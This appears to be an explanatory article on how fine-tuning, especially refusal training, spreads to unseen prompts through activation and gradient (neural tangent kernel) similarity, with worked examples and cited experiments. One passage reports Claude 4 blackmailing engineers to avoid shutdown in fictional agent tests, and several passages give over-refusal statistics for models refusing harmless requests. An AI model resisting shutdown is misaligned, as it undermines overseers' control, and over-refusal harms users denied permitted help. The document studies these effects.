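# How pretrained representation similarity carries fine-tuning effects to unseen inputs

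## What can fine-tuning change on inputs it never contained?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers make such a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone of declining to answer them. Fine-tuning instills those habits by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

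The examples chosen for fine-tuning are few compared with what people later type, so a deployed model almost always handles inputs that fine-tuning never contained. Developers rely on the effects of training to extend to those inputs. Often the effects do, but sometimes they don't extend far enough, and sometimes they change the model's behavior on inputs where nobody wanted a change.

### What training adjusts

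A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model used in many experiments, has about seven billion. For any training example, the gradient lists how fast the model's error on that example changes as each parameter changes. A training step adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step that improves its answer to one prompt can also change its answers to others.

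A language model processes a prompt in layers, each working on the output of the one before. At every layer, it produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The model's parameters are fixed after training, but its activations differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers treat activations as a record of how the model represents what it has read. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, for example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by their activations at layers 32 and 64 of a 64-layer model. They used only the activations at the prompt's last token, because that position often holds the information most relevant to what the model writes next.

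Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. Preference training uses comparisons between answers to shift the model toward the kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones; in safety work, the reward can come from a simple rule that checks whether an answer was harmful. Many experiments save compute by using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small set of added weights. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the gradient of these added weights is less than 2% of the size of the full model. Findings from LoRA may not all hold when training changes every parameter, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

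Any of these methods can install a safety disposition, a trained tendency to act safely, such as refusing harmful requests. It takes little data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning examples and the model then answered about 95% of harmful prompts safely. They repeated the method on two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Both models then gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. A thousand examples can't cover every harmful request, so most of that protection must come from the training's effect spreading to requests it didn't include.

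### One request in unfamiliar settings

An input is outside the training distribution when the process that produced the training examples would almost never have produced it. This is a matter of degree. If everyone who wrote a safety dataset wrote in English, a Hausa question about burglary is outside its distribution, while a new English phrasing of the same question is within it, even though that phrasing is new to the model.

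*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse this request and thousands like it in English chat. One user then asks for the same thing in Hausa. Another runs the model as an agent, which acts by calling tools such as an email client or a command line, and stealing the documents is one step in a longer job. A third asks for help with a kind of theft that no training example covered.

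Refusals can carry over to unseen inputs, including those in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a test exercise scored by human annotators, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than those in English. The gap varied with the type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's training, and strongest for intellectual property.

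On inputs that fine-tuning never contained, a model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it would show from pretraining alone. Anthropic thinks this happened with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down when it acted as an agent in fictional test scenarios. Nearly all of its safety training had been chat without tools, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now think that this gap was largely responsible. In their view, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go. In support of this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it was then less likely to act as the character it had been trained to be.

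Falling back can be hard to detect from a model's replies alone. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unsafe prompts in ten African languages and found that many replies were unhelpful only because they were so poorly written. Counting these replies as refusals would credit safety training for what is really a poor command of a language such as Wolof or Twi, and the apparent safety would disappear once the model's command of that language improved.

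Fine-tuning could also spread refusal to harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Xue and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet question, for example, became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. Training only on refusals is extreme, but the model still refused 71% when ordinary helpful examples carried 80% of the weight in training. The rate fell as paraphrases moved away from the original wording and content, down to 45% for the loosest versions, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

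Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect with less contrived prompts. Their fine-tuned models refused more than 20% of harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Refusals of these requests rose along with refusals of truly harmful ones as training continued.

Current models still show the trade-off in some areas. In coding-agent cyber tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones, according to its June 2026 system card, the document of test results Anthropic released with the model. Yet Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias, so the company has evidently found ways to limit the spread of refusals to harmless requests, at least in the areas it tests.

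One model can show several of these outcomes at once. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in twelve South Asian languages and used GPT-4o to label each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Some models refused benign prompts in the less common scripts, and others let unsafe content through. All twelve versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because one differing label breaks the match. If each version independently kept the usual label 84% of the time, all twelve would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Even then, each version would have about a one-in-six chance of getting a different label, which is a large risk for anyone who tested a model in one language and deployed it in twelve.

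### Three senses in which prompts are alike

Saying that training spreads to similar inputs is an ambiguous explanation of these effects, because "similar" has at least three meanings here, and inputs can be similar in one sense but not in another.

Shared wording is the most obvious kind of similarity between inputs. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The two questions share much of their wording but nothing else that matters.

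Activation similarity is how closely the activation vectors of two inputs point in the same direction. Researchers often measure it by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result depends on the layer and token position.

Gradient similarity measures how a small training step on one input would change the model's output on another. It is the inner product of the output's gradients on the two inputs, found by multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the products. The function that returns this inner product for any two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) applied to language models. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and its output has gradient (2, 1) on prompt A and (1, 3) on prompt B. The inner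 product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so a small gradient step that raises the output on A also raises the output on B. If the gradient on prompt C is (1, −2), its inner product with A's gradient is zero, and the same step leaves the output on C unchanged, even if A and C look alike.

In an experiment by Xia and colleagues, these senses of similarity led to different choices. They wanted to find the most useful examples for a given task among about 270,000 training examples. One target was a question in Bengali about a passage of Bengali history, asking when Bengal was divided. Matching by wording ranked a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise about cricket first. Matching by activations, read at the last layer and last token, selected a Bengali hate-speech classification task. Matching by gradients selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers, asking what year someone first showed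 they were possible.

The Bengali history question and the English computing question have similar gradients but very different wording. Both ask the model to find a date in a passage, and the gradients apparently reflect that shared task. Activation similarity instead ranked Bengali texts with quite different tasks above the English question, though another layer might have given a different ranking. If gradient similarity also determines how refusal training generalizes, English safety training could in principle affect a Bengali request that has no visible resemblance to the training examples.

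Gradient distance may help predict how fine-tuning affects a target task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) sorted candidate training examples into ten groups by their distance from a target task, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With gradient distance, the nearest group produced the lowest error on all five target tasks, and error rose steadily with distance. With activation distance, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and on one task the farthest group did best. But error here measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, not whether the model answers incorrectly. On four of the five tasks, choosing the nearest examples with a separate text-encoding model gave better final scores than choosing them by gradient distance. Refusal depends on what the model finally outputs, so the gap between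 error and performance is a real concern for predicting refusal from gradients.

### The similarity account

The claim to be tested is that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior on an unseen prompt in proportion to how similar the pretrained model's representation of that prompt was to its representations of the fine-tuning prompts. If this is right, the trained behavior carries over to prompts with high similarity, whether or not that is wanted, while behavior on prompts with low similarity stays as it was after pretraining.

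Representation similarity is an appealing explanation because it alone would account for three different outcomes. A harmful request in French might be close enough to the English training prompts to be refused too, while the same request in Twi might be too far away. A harmless question about killing a Python process might be close enough to be refused by mistake. The explanation would also apply to harmful training, including emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

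Supporters of this idea mean different things by it. According to Lu and colleagues, training on one prompt and answer raises the probability of that answer to another prompt roughly in proportion to the gradient similarity of the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues look at activations instead, and hypothesize that prompts that overlap more with the training prompts shift in more similar ways. Given the Bengali result, the two versions could easily make opposite predictions about the same request.

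Similarity in the pretrained model predicts little if fine-tuning changes which prompts are similar as it goes along. Lu and colleagues tracked 25 harmful, 25 harmful-looking and 25 ordinary prompts through safety training, and found that the similarity between harmful and harmful-looking prompts started high and stayed about level. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also describes gradient similarity as relatively stable during training, though its example uses images of handwritten digits.

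Xia and colleagues report a contrary result. Their method, which uses gradients to select training examples, worked only after a short warm-up round of fine-tuning. Examples selected with gradients from the untouched pretrained model led to an average score of 46.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for gradients taken after the warm-up. They had to use a simpler formula for the pretrained gradients, which may explain part of the difference, but they also suspect that gradients change substantially at the start of fine-tuning.

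The effect of fine-tuning on unseen prompts depends on the training answers as well as on prompt similarity. Kim and Kim split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock refusal statement and an explanation of the reasons. Training on the explanations alone led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, at a comparable level of safety. Changing the answers this way need not change the harmful prompts or the pretrained model's representations of them, so prompt similarity alone cannot explain the difference in refusals.

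## How does one training step alter the answer to another prompt?

A formula gives the effect of one training step on a model's answer to a prompt outside the training data. The effect depends on the training answers and on how similar the prompt is to the training prompts. The formula holds for any model trained by gradient descent.

### From one step to the neural tangent kernel

For simplicity, we treat the model's output on a prompt x as a single number, f(x), such as its score for starting the reply with a refusal. The gradient g(x) lists how fast f(x) changes as each parameter increases. The training loss measures how bad the output is, and the output error e is the rate at which the loss changes as f(x) increases. If the loss is half the squared distance from a target, e is f(x) minus the target, so it is negative when the output is too low.

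A parameter affects the loss only through the output, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is e × g(x). Gradient descent moves the parameters against it, and the learning rate η sets how far:

change in parameters = −η × e × g(x)

Now take a second prompt, x′, that is not in the training data. For a small change in the parameters, its output changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that change. This is a first-order expansion, which treats the output as a straight line over the length of the step. Substituting the step gives:

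change in f(x′) ≈ −η × e × [g(x′) · g(x)]

The bracketed term is the gradient similarity of the two prompts, also known as the neural tangent kernel, K(x′, x), which researchers call empirical when they compute it on an actual network. Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the formula's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the gradients stay bounded. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter.

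Of the three factors, only the kernel involves x′. The error depends on the training example, and if the model already answers that example perfectly, the step changes no answers, however similar the prompts are. For one small step, the answers to unseen prompts change in proportion to their similarity to the training prompt, as measured by the kernel. This follows from calculus alone. It is still unknown whether the proportionality holds over thousands of steps, and whether activation similarity, which takes far less compute to measure, can substitute for the kernel.

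### Where activations come in

Activations are part of the kernel. Consider one weight matrix W inside the network, which takes in an activation vector h and puts out W times h. Let b be the backward signal, the list of how fast the final output would rise as each entry of W's result rises. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th entry of h and adds the product to the i-th entry of the result, so the gradient for that weight is bᵢ × hⱼ. Multiplying the gradients of two prompts weight by weight and adding everything up gives:

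contribution of W to K(x′, x) = (h′ · h) × (b′ · b)

The first factor is the inner product of the incoming activations. The second compares the backward signals, which describe how each prompt's output depends on this layer's output. If two prompts have nearly identical activations but perpendicular backward signals, the update to this matrix from training on one doesn't change the output for the other. If the backward signals point in opposite directions, the update moves the second prompt's output in the opposite direction from the first's.

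The kernel is the sum of such terms over every weight matrix being trained. A language model applies each matrix at every token of the prompt, so the sum also runs over all pairs of tokens, one from each prompt. Comparing activations at one layer and the last token captures only one factor of one term, so activation similarity and gradient similarity can easily differ, as they did for the Bengali history question.

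The two agree exactly in one case, when training changes only a linear head, a final layer that multiplies each activation entry by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient of the output is then the activation itself, so the kernel is h′ · h.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.5 and the output on the training prompt is 2 too low, so e is −2 and −η × e is 1. Each output then moves by its kernel value. The training prompt has activation (1, 0), a paraphrase of it has (0.9, 0.4), and an unrelated prompt has (0, 1). In the right half of the table, every activation also has a third entry of 1, which represents the chat format the prompts share.

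| Prompt | Activation | Output moves by | Activation with shared format | Output moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 0, 1) | 2.0 |
| Paraphrase | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.4, 1) | 1.9 |
| Unrelated prompt | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 1.0 |

With the shared entry, the unrelated prompt moves half as far as the prompt in training. If the output is a refusal score, training on a request for a bomb also moves a request for a pancake recipe toward refusal, because the two share a format. The paraphrase moves less than the pancake request if it is taken out of the chat format, which is worse for safety. Its activation is then (0.9, 0.4, 0), and it moves by only 0.9. These numbers are invented, but any component that all training prompts share will have this effect, and the size of the effect depends on how large that component is relative to the content.

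The example also shows a weakness of cosine similarity, which ignores length. Doubling the paraphrase's activation in the left half to (1.8, 0.8) leaves its cosine with the training prompt unchanged but doubles its movement to 1.8.

### Many steps and many examples

Fine-tuning takes many steps on many examples. The formula applies to each step, but the gradients in it are those of the current model, which training keeps changing. The linear account assumes that they hardly change, so that the pretrained kernel serves throughout. Malladi and colleagues split this into two conditions: each step's effect must follow the first-order expansion, and each prompt's gradient must stay close to its value before fine-tuning. When both hold, every step on training prompt xᵢ adds some multiple of K(x′, xᵢ) to the output on x′, and the total after training is:

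f(x′) = f₀(x′) + α₁K(x′, x₁) + α₂K(x′, x₂) + … + αₙK(x′, xₙ)

Here f₀ is the pretrained model's output and the α's are weights that training settles. This is kernel regression. With a squared loss and training that continues until every training output hits its target, the weights have a closed form, α = K⁻¹(y − f₀), where K is the table of kernel values among the training prompts, y lists the targets and f₀ lists the pretrained outputs on those prompts. (The formula needs the table to be invertible.)

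The first term is the pretraining prior. If a prompt's kernel with every training prompt is zero, its output stays the same as the pretrained model's, however long training lasts.

The weights in the rest of the formula can be negative, so effects do not simply spread in proportion to similarity. In the right half of the table, training on the first prompt alone gives it a weight of 1, and a new prompt that shares only the chat format with it, (0, 0, 1), moves by 1.0. Adding the unrelated prompt to the training data, with its pretrained output as its target, gives the first prompt a weight of 4/3 and the unrelated prompt a weight of −2/3. The new prompt then moves by 4/3 − 2/3, or about 0.67, so the second example cancels a third of the spillover. The paraphrase still moves by 1.6, down from 1.9.

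Adding ordinary helpful examples should therefore reduce over-refusal, even on prompts that resemble none of them in content, but it should also make the model somewhat less likely to refuse harmful paraphrases. Xue and colleagues found that over-refusal fell when they mixed in such examples. Similarity to the refusal prompts can't predict the outcome by itself, because similarity to the rest of the training data also matters.

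Experiments must determine how much the kernel changes during real fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland think that a strictly constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models, but that a slowly changing one seems reasonable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* relies on the still weaker assumption that the ranking of which inputs affect which others stays about the same. In its handwritten-digit example, the kernel's size changed a great deal during training, but the ranking mostly held. A stable ranking would be enough to predict which prompts' answers will change most after one step, but solving the regression requires the kernel's actual values.

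### From one output to token probabilities

A language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total. Ren and Sutherland extend the one-step formula to this case. For a training prompt x with correct next token y, the change in the log-probabilities on x′ is approximately:

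change in log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the error, now a list with one entry per token. Each entry is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. K is now a square table that relates every token's score on one prompt to every token's score on the other. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for x′. It subtracts the probability-weighted average score change from each token's score change, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

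A small example shows why A matters. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on the training prompt, and the training target is "Sorry". The error is then (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). With the same linear head, learning rate of 0.5 and kernel value of 0.9 for the paraphrase as before, the score of "Sorry" on the unseen prompt rises by about 0.41, while the other two scores fall by 0.27 and 0.14. If the unseen prompt starts with the same probabilities as the training prompt, its chance of opening with "Sorry" goes from 10% to about 17%. If that chance starts at 0.1%, the same score changes raise it to about 0.19%. The relative increase is similar, but in the second case the model still almost never refuses. Two prompts with identical kernel values with the training data can therefore end up with different behavior, because the pretrained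 model gave them different starting probabilities.

A whole answer is a sequence of such predictions. During training, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the correct answer up to that point, so each input the kernel compares is a prompt plus a partial answer. Learning one answer can therefore raise or lower the probability of other answers to the same question.

To observe this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from a dialogue dataset, then repeated this with a second dataset. Every 25 updates, they recorded the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The log-probabilities of the trained answers rose throughout. Those of rephrasings, which the model was not trained on, tended to rise a little and then fall, and those of scrambled versions of the same words fell from the start.

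Ren and Sutherland explain the pattern with two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of responses that the kernel treats as similar, while the answer's growing share of the probability lowers that of all other responses. As the model learns the answer, the error shrinks, so the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. Scrambled text has so little kernel similarity to the answer that its probability only falls.

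During training, the correct answer to a different question in the training set kept becoming more likely as a response to the question at hand. The model never saw the two paired, but some of the effect of training on that answer carried over. This finding is relevant to refusals because, for any ordinary prompt, a stock refusal is also the answer to a different question.

These experiments support the decomposition less directly than they seem to, because Ren and Sutherland tracked probabilities without measuring the kernel and had to judge by intuition which responses were similar. When the probability of a randomly generated English sentence also rose at first, they attributed this to the sentence being standard English, like the answers. That may be right, but such a flexible explanation would be hard to refute.

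Their evidence on what counts as similar is also mixed. Rephrasings that kept an answer's format usually had higher probabilities than those that kept its meaning. This suggested to them that fine-tuning may respond more to format. But when they compared training-set prompts with test-set prompts, the rephrasings that kept the meaning appeared to benefit more.

Preference training changes the error and leaves the other two factors mostly unchanged. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example raises a preferred answer and lowers a rejected one. Lowering the rejected answer also shifts probability among the other tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and training pushes down a very unlikely rival. The gradient lowers the rival's score and raises the dominant token's score by about 0.8 times as much. Because the rival had almost no probability to lose, the main result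 is that the dominant token gains probability at the expense of all the others.

During DPO, nearly every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the sequence of likeliest tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). They call this shift the squeezing effect. So even on the training prompts, the behavior that gains most may be one nobody meant to teach. Through the kernel, this unintended change would spread to similar prompts along with the intended one.

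### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Most language-model training doesn't use plain gradient descent. It uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. Early in training and at a small learning rate, the division roughly cancels the size of each gradient entry and leaves its sign. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel:

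change in f(x′) ≈ −η × sign(e) × [g(x′) · sign(g(x))]

The effect no longer depends on the size of the error or the sizes of the training prompt's gradient entries. This can change which prompts are similar. The toy prompts A and C from earlier had gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2), so a plain gradient step on A left the output on C unchanged. The signs of A's gradient are (1, 1), and their inner product with C's gradient is −1, so under the sign-based kernel, a step that raises the output on A lowers the output on C. The kernel is also asymmetric. The signs of C's gradient are (1, −1), and their inner product with A's gradient is +1, so a step that raises the output on C also raises the output on A.

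An asymmetric kernel makes the regression hard to solve, so Malladi and colleagues also use a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. Neither version covers long training runs, where Adam's steps depend on the whole history of gradients. Gradient similarity measured with the ordinary kernel doesn't fully match how Adam updates a model.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

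Lu and colleagues use Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to explain over-refusal. They argue that refusals learned in safety training spread from one harmful prompt to another because harmful prompts have high kernel values with one another. Questions like the one about killing a Python process also have high kernel values with harmful prompts, so the refusals spread to them too. Lu and colleagues treat the effect as proportional to K, which leaves out the differences in starting probability that A captures.

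The full kernel is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so they estimate a small block of it. They use only the first token of the reply, citing earlier evidence that it largely determines whether the model refuses. For each prompt, they pick a few of the most likely first tokens. They compute the gradient of one token's score on the training prompt, shift the parameters slightly along that gradient and then against it, and record how much the scores on the other prompt change. Repeating this for each chosen token fills in the block. They then take the square root of the sum of the block's squared entries and divide it by the same quantity for the other prompt paired with itself.

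Squaring discards the signs, so a high value means that training on one prompt greatly changes the model's answer to the other, but it doesn't show in which direction. If the model has not yet learned to refuse, its most likely first tokens may not include a refusal. The measure is therefore better evidence that two prompts are coupled in general than that refusal transfers from one to the other.

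By this measure, harmful and harmful-looking prompts stayed similar throughout safety training. Harmful-looking prompts were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other, which Lu and colleagues attributed to a flaw left by pretraining. Refusals also spread to ordinary prompts. Early in the training of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest of their three models, the probability of refusing "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" reached about 10%. A shared chat-format component would produce this, but they didn't test for one.

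High similarity and high over-refusal are only correlated, so their intervention is more interesting. Before safety training, they added a short contrastive stage that pushes the activations of 500 harmful prompts away from those of 250 harmless but harmful-looking prompts at a middle layer (13 in the Qwen models, 15 in Llama 3 8B), with all later layers frozen. They then ran ordinary safety training on the same data as before. For comparison, they also tried adding the harmful-looking prompts directly to the safety training data.

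The table gives the results on two sets of harmless prompts that played no part in training, OR-Bench and PHTest, and on harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Safety training only | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 86% | 81% |
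| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety training only | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety training only | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | Harmless prompts added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 90% | 91% |

Lu and colleagues give the smallest model's OR-Bench score after the contrastive stage as 83% in one place and 93% in another, but the pattern holds with either figure. After that stage, the 7B model answered twice as many OR-Bench prompts with almost no loss of safety, and its estimated kernel between harmful and harmful-looking prompts fell substantially. However, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the two larger models' general answers to those of the plain safety-trained versions only about 46% of the time.

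The kernel explanation predicts this result, and adding the same harmless prompts to the ordinary training data did much less. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The contrastive stage updated whole layers, while the safety training used LoRA, and nobody checked whether pushing apart two arbitrary groups of prompts would also have reduced refusals. SCANS, a rival method that adjusts activations while the model runs, scored 86% on OR-Bench with Llama 3 8B, though its safety score was 88%. Over-refusal can evidently fall without retraining the model to separate the two kinds of prompt.

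Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that pushing activations apart must lower the kernel, but it contains a mistake. They show that A ≤ B and B ≥ C, then conclude that A ≤ C, which doesn't follow. The product formula for a single weight matrix gives a sounder reason to expect the effect. If the incoming activations of two prompts become perpendicular, the matrix that multiplies them contributes nothing to the kernel, whatever the backward signals are. But that covers only one matrix and one pair of token positions, and the other terms in the sum could stay high.

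The contrastive stage acts on activations and also lowers the kernel, so its success doesn't show whether activation similarity or kernel similarity spreads refusal to harmless prompts. Telling them apart would require an intervention that changes one and holds the other fixed.

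## When does the linear account hold for language models?

The linear account requires that the outputs change linearly with the parameters and that each prompt's gradient stay as it was before fine-tuning.

### Testing the two conditions

To test the first condition, Malladi and colleagues fine-tune a model as usual and record how much each parameter changed. They multiply these changes by the pretrained gradients and add the result to the pretrained outputs to get the outputs a perfectly linear model would have after the same changes. They consider the condition met if this linearized model achieves at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For the second condition, they compute the kernel before and after fine-tuning and require the average relative distance between the two kernels' entries to be less than 2.

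Another check is whether kernel regression on the pretrained gradients, with no fine-tuning, reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The linear account requires passing this check, but passing doesn't prove the account holds, because fine-tuning might solve the same task in a different way.

The thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues picked by hand, are lenient. A relative distance of 2 would allow a typical kernel entry to triple. The conditions also overlap, because the linearized model would be exact if the gradients stayed fixed. Yet many runs passed the second test and failed the first, so their gradients must have changed in ways the second test did not detect.

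### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each task with five different training sets. They phrased each task as a blank to fill. For example, they added "It was" and a blank after a film review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

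The table gives the accuracy on eight of the tasks with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% | 1.2 |
| Entailment between sentences (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% | 2.4 |
| Polarity of short phrases (MPQA) | 84.8% | 81.2% | 3.6 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 72.8% | 67.3% | 5.5 |
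| Entailment, three labels (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% | 8.3 |
| Entailment, three labels (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 11.8 |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 15.4 |

With 16 examples per label, the gap on TREC was 24 points. Kernel regression consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning also met both conditions on eight of those 12.

When Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a new classifier attached to the model, the gap reached 16 points on tasks where it had been 3 with the prompt.

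Their explanation is that each training step is proportional to the output error, so a model that already nearly solves the task needs only small steps, and its gradients change little. A good prompt turns the task into filling in a plausible word, which the model was trained to do in pretraining. But a new classifier with random weights starts with large errors however good the pretrained model is. Malladi and colleagues prove that both conditions hold in the limit of an infinitely wide network if the starting error vanishes in that limit. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also derives a stable kernel for sufficiently wide networks with transformer decoders, the kind of layer in today's chat models, when training starts from pretrained weights.

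Malladi and colleagues blame poor prompts for the failures. The TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon, and on MNLI and SNLI the label "Maybe" made the sentence ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. Before fine-tuning, the model did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, and close to chance on RTE, where the kernel succeeded. The kernel also solved AG News, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned model was too large for the training to stay linear. Developers choose settings for performance, so they may use nonlinear training even on a task that linear training could solve.

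If the starting error determines how well the linear account holds, the account should be least reliable when developers first teach a pretrained model to refuse. A model that gives a refusal a probability of 0.1% has almost the largest possible error on that example. The account should be more reliable when developers later train a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### A bound on the departure from linearity

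Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep the model close to linear by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the current and the pretrained parameters. For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove that the distance between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation after training time t is at most:

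2L²E × (4ME/λ + 1) × (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

E is the size of the model's error on the training data before fine-tuning, and λ is the strength of the penalty. L limits how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move, and M limits how fast the gradients can change.

As the penalty λ goes to zero, the bound becomes 4L²ME²t². If the gradients never change, M is zero and so is the distance. Halving either the starting error or the training time cuts the bound to a quarter. This agrees with the argument from small errors and also shows that longer training weakens the guarantee.

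With a very strong penalty, the bound is about 2L²Et. This grows more slowly over a long run, but it doesn't vanish even when M is zero, because the linear model in the comparison has no penalty and keeps learning while the penalty limits how much the real model learns. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues claim the result only for penalized fine-tuning. L and M are valid only near the pretrained parameters, and a long run without a penalty can leave that region.

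The paper's main experiments trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On film-review sentiment, the strongest penalty reduced the measured distance from 2.79 to 1.71 but lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties increased the distance, to as much as 3.40. So a penalty can reduce the distance, but the effect is less regular than the paper's summary suggests.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict performance before training from the kernel's eigenvalues, which determine how quickly kernel regression learns different patterns in the data. They used the condition number, roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, computed from only 32 training examples. When they trained the same layers on four tasks, accuracy rose as the condition number fell: 2,320 for judging grammar (73% accuracy), 451 for film sentiment (84%), 39 for Yelp reviews (88%) and 10 for IMDb reviews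 (89%).

The prediction was much weaker within a task. On IMDb, two choices of layers gave condition numbers of 179 and 5,899, but both led to about 89.5% accuracy. The order was also imperfect for OPT-125M, a small model that continues text. The condition number may therefore mostly reflect how hard a task is. It also describes only the training examples, so it can't show which unseen prompts will change.

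### Measurements on larger chat models

Those models are all much smaller than current chat models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence at a larger scale. It tracks the kernels of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B during LoRA training on financial sentiment. The kernels changed in size but hardly in direction. Treated as one long list of numbers, each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its starting value. A change in size alone is harmless to the linear account because it only speeds up or slows down the same training.

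This stability was useful in practice. Wang and colleagues used the initial kernel to choose 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 examples from a specialist field. Average scores rose by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with less than one point from the specialist examples alone. (Randomly chosen general examples also helped, but less.)

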